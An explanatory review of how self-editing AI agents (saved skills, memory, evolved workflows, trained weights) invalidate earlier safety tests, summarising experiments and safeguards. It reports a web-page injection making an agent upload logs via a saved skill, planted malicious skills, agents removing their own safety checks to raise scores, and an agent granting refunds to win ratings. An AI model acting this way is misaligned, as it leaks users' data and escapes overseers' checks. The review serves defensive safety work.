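Before release, developers may test whether an agent refuses harmful requests, protects private data and avoids destructive commands. If the agent then edits itself, those results may no longer apply. The argument has three steps:

1. A safety test describes the agent that the developers tested.
2. An agent that edits itself differs from the tested agent after its first edit.
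3. The test therefore covers the running agent only if something limits what the edits can do, or if someone tests the agent again.

### The tested agent and the running agent

A test samples the behaviour of one set of weights θ with one harness c, and strictly speaking its results apply only to that pair. Developers still rely on old test results after minor changes to ordinary software, which is reasonable when small edits have small effects. But small edits to an agent sometimes have large effects. For example, adding a single check stopped an evolved coding agent from fixing any bugs.

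How much the second step matters depends on how long the edits last. Live-SWE-agent begins every task with the same weights and harness. A safety test that lets it write tools also covers the tool-writing, at least for similar tasks. The agent returns to its tested state when the task ends, although a file that a faulty script deleted stays deleted.

Saved skills are harder to cover in safety testing because the agent's behaviour on its 500th task can depend on the previous 499. Two copies of the same tested agent may differ within a day.

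Developers can test the final version of an evolved program, or of weights trained before release, so self-editing at that stage undermines safety testing only if they rely on tests of an earlier version. Weights that keep changing in use, however, can alter the agent's behaviour on any request after those tests.

*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) lists six methods that train a model together with a skill library. All six test the model only with its own library, so the results may not hold once the library changes.

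The kinds of edit also differ in what people can do about a bad one:

| Edit | Can people read it? | Can they test it before use? | Can they trace a fault to it? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool discarded after a task | Yes, but usually only afterwards | Rarely, because the agent runs it at once | Yes, from the trajectory | It disappears by itself, but its outside effects remain |
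| Saved skill | Yes | Yes | Only if the library records its origin and use | Yes, but copies may survive |
| Evolved program | Yes, with effort | Yes, before release | Yes, through the archive | Yes, by restoring an earlier version |
| Trained weights | No | Yes, through the model's behaviour | Rarely | Only by restoring a saved copy and losing later training |

Developers can search the archive of the Mendel Gödel Machine, by Liu and colleagues, for the edit that introduced a fault. But the archive's test results show only whether each agent solved coding tasks. To find an unsafe edit, developers would have to run safety tests on the stored versions.

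Removing a bad skill can be hard because the agent may have summarised it in its memory or used it to write other skills. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, points out that one success proves an attack works, while a repair must hold wherever the bad content could return. The survey found little evidence on repairing these summaries and derived skills, or on how agents behave once they start adapting again.

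### How an early error could grow

In their June 2026 safety survey, Lin and colleagues define a self-evolving agent as one that makes lasting changes to itself on its own initiative, guided by some measure of success. They divide the process into five stages:

- Bootstrap: developers set the initial weights, tools, permissions and goals.
- Propose: the agent generates possible changes to itself.
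- Evaluate: the system scores them.
- Commit: the system saves the changes it accepts.
- Serve: the changed agent works for users, and its experience feeds the next proposals.

Suppose a web page tricks the calendar agent into sending its logs to an outside address. If the agent had no memory, the problem would end with the session. A self-evolving agent might propose a bug-fixing skill that includes the upload. The skill passes evaluation because the tests check only whether the bug is gone. Once the system saves the skill, every agent that loads it also sends out its logs, and their successful repairs count as evidence in favor of similar skills.

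Lin and colleagues describe seven effects that can amplify an error, and several appear in this example. Later versions inherit the fault directly, selection favours capability when nothing measures safety, and the agent has no reason to drop a skill that works. The most serious effect arises when the agent can edit its own safety checks, because an agent searching for higher scores may find that removing a check helps.

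Small losses could also add up. If each generation lost 1% of its remaining safety compliance, about 61% of the original level (0.99⁵⁰) would be left after 50 generations. Lin and colleagues offer this calculation as an illustration, not a measurement, and experiments have found less regular patterns.

### Measured declines in safety

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) reports the broadest experiments, which tested agents before and after changes to their memory, workflow and weights. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and saved strategies from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this process and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt.

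In another case, a search improved an agent's workflow on ordinary programming exercises, and the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts at each request and chose the best. For a harmful request, it sometimes chose the most detailed attempt, which was also the most dangerous.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless experience alone could make agents less safe. The agents, whose weights stayed frozen, saved experience from ordinary web or household tasks and then received harmful tasks. The share of harmful tasks they completed rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. The table includes two of the web results alongside those of Shao and colleagues.

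| Model | What changed | Harmful tasks completed before | Harmful tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Saved coding strategies | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Evolved coding workflow | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | Saved web experience | 37% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Saved web experience | 17% | 23% |

In a second version of the experiment, where agents kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o completed 51% of the harmful web tasks. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length, it completed 38%, so longer prompts did not cause the higher rate. They conclude that the experience teaches agents how to carry out tasks but not when to refuse.

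Some of the increase reflects greater competence rather than less caution. Among household tasks where experience made an agent's response unsafe, 18–39% of the changes, depending on the model, came mainly from better formatting, which let the agent complete a task it had previously failed. Including experience of refusing harmful tasks reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

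Failures can also increase because the agent's work changes. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on a mailbox from Enron as the company approached collapse. Safety violations accumulated with and without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from that of the changing emails, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at intervals and gave each copy the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the agent answered the same request safely without memory.

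The violation rate rose with most memory designs and reached 30–50% for some on simulated office work. A design that kept only recent messages mostly stayed at 10–20%. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but followed the same trend.

In a separate test with 20 software tasks, agents exposed more passwords and other credentials as unrelated notes filled their memory. This happened in all seven combinations of model and platform.

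This method offers a way around the third step of the argument. Developers can't test every memory an agent might build up, but they can put the agent through months of simulated work and test it along the way. The results should apply to deployments with a similar history, even if nobody retests the agent after every edit.

Shao and colleagues tested agents that write their own tools on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task might lead the agent to write a tool for unpacking archives, and the second might supply an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The tool was faulty in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Testing each tool before saving it would therefore miss almost half of these failures. The experiment didn't include agents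 that don't write tools, so it shows a risk but not that writing tools made the agents less safe.

Models gradually became less safe when Shao and colleagues trained them on programming problems that the models had written themselves. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before training on its own problems.

Changes to memory can have more sudden effects. A simulated customer-service agent stayed safe for about 60 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. That result comes from only ten test requests, but it shows how an agent could pass one scheduled test and become unsafe well before the next.

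### Whether people can oversee text and code

People can read a skill file but not a weight update, which is a good reason to prefer changes to text and code. The usual objection is that large skill libraries also become too big for people to review. At ten minutes per skill, a reviewer would need 25 hours to read the 150 skills that the traffic-simulation agent SimSkill collected. Skills can also cause harm in combination, and reviewing all 11,175 pairs of those skills would take over 1,800 hours at ten minutes per pair.

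*Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a shift towards automated evaluation as skill libraries grow. This is consistent with the reply, but it doesn't show how many unsafe skills human reviewers would miss.

A reviewer with unlimited time could still miss the dangers in these experiments. The experience in Zhao and colleagues' study came only from harmless tasks, and choosing the best of three attempts looks like a sensible feature. Readable edits therefore help people find and remove a known fault more than they help them foresee one, though this is still an advantage over changes to weights.

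### Safeguards and their results

Many systems run agents in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and processes. A container can block network access, which would prevent the calendar agent from uploading its logs, regardless of the instructions in its skills. A limit like this holds after every later edit as long as the agent can't change it, which is why Lin and colleagues recommend keeping critical safety rules outside the part of the system that evolves.

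Running agents in containers doesn't make the skills they save safe to reuse elsewhere. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a new container for every task and kept only the skill library. The agents worked through a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, then received three harmless ones in a new session. In one example, a user has the agent write a script that automatically sends private settings to an outside address and save it as the standard setup. A later request for the standard setup causes the same leak. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session.

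Mao, Zhao and colleagues then added two checks. When an agent saves a skill, a model looks for dangerous passages, which the system may delete or narrow. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk, and retires skills that keep causing harm. On one agent platform, this reduced harm in the new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, or from 16 to 3 of the 75 tasks, but the repairs also removed some useful steps. A more careful version preserved most of the agent's usefulness and still cut harm by 16 percentage points.

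Acceptance tests can include safety as well as performance. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changes one part of the harness at a time and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It keeps the edit only if the average score rises by a set margin without any loss of safety or ordinary performance. It also trains the model's weights. With Qwen3.5-4B, the score for harmful behaviour on the AgentHarm benchmark fell from 56.5 to 12.3. It is unknown how much of this improvement came from the acceptance test, but self-evolution can evidently make an agent safer when safety is part of the goal.

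Safety tests can still miss rare harms. If an edit causes harm in 1% of tasks, a test of 60 tasks will miss it about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). Developers would need 299 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and they would have to repeat the test for later edits. The test can also reveal only the kinds of harm that its tasks can trigger. Meta-Harness's validation gate, for example, missed damage to earlier types of task.

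A monitor can also check what the agent retrieves from memory before the agent answers. One built by Al-Tawaha and colleagues caught 97–98% of memory-related violations this way. Judging from its other scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, so it would work better as a trigger for a second check than as an automatic block.

Version history lets people reverse a bad edit after they discover it. El Hattami and colleagues recommend it for saved workflows because one mistaken update can silently corrupt later behaviour. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete copy of an agent's memory after every change. In its evaluation, agents answered questions about an earlier point in a conversation, and the score measured how closely their answers matched the correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% when its old memory was restored, compared with 2.3% when it kept its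 current memory and was told to ignore later events.

Choosing the right version is much harder. When users described the version they wanted in ordinary language, the system picked the exact version only 20.5% of the time on one benchmark and 33.4% on another. Using version numbers avoids this problem if someone knows when the fault began. Restoring the memory also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

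Human approval worked best in Lin and colleagues' case studies. They tried to add 40 malicious skills or memories to each of two open-source assistants. One assistant queued every addition until the user approved it, and none got through without consent. The other had an automated scanner for skills that users install, which blocked only one of the 40. Skills that this assistant wrote for itself bypassed the scanner, and all 40 attacks succeeded by that route.

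The experiment tested only whether the system waited for permission, so the approval queue's perfect score doesn't show that users would have rejected the malicious additions. A user who receives dozens of requests a day may approve them without reading them. An attack also counted as successful once the assistant had saved it, whether or not it later caused harm. The clearest finding is that the second assistant had a safeguard, but it did not cover the agent's own edits.
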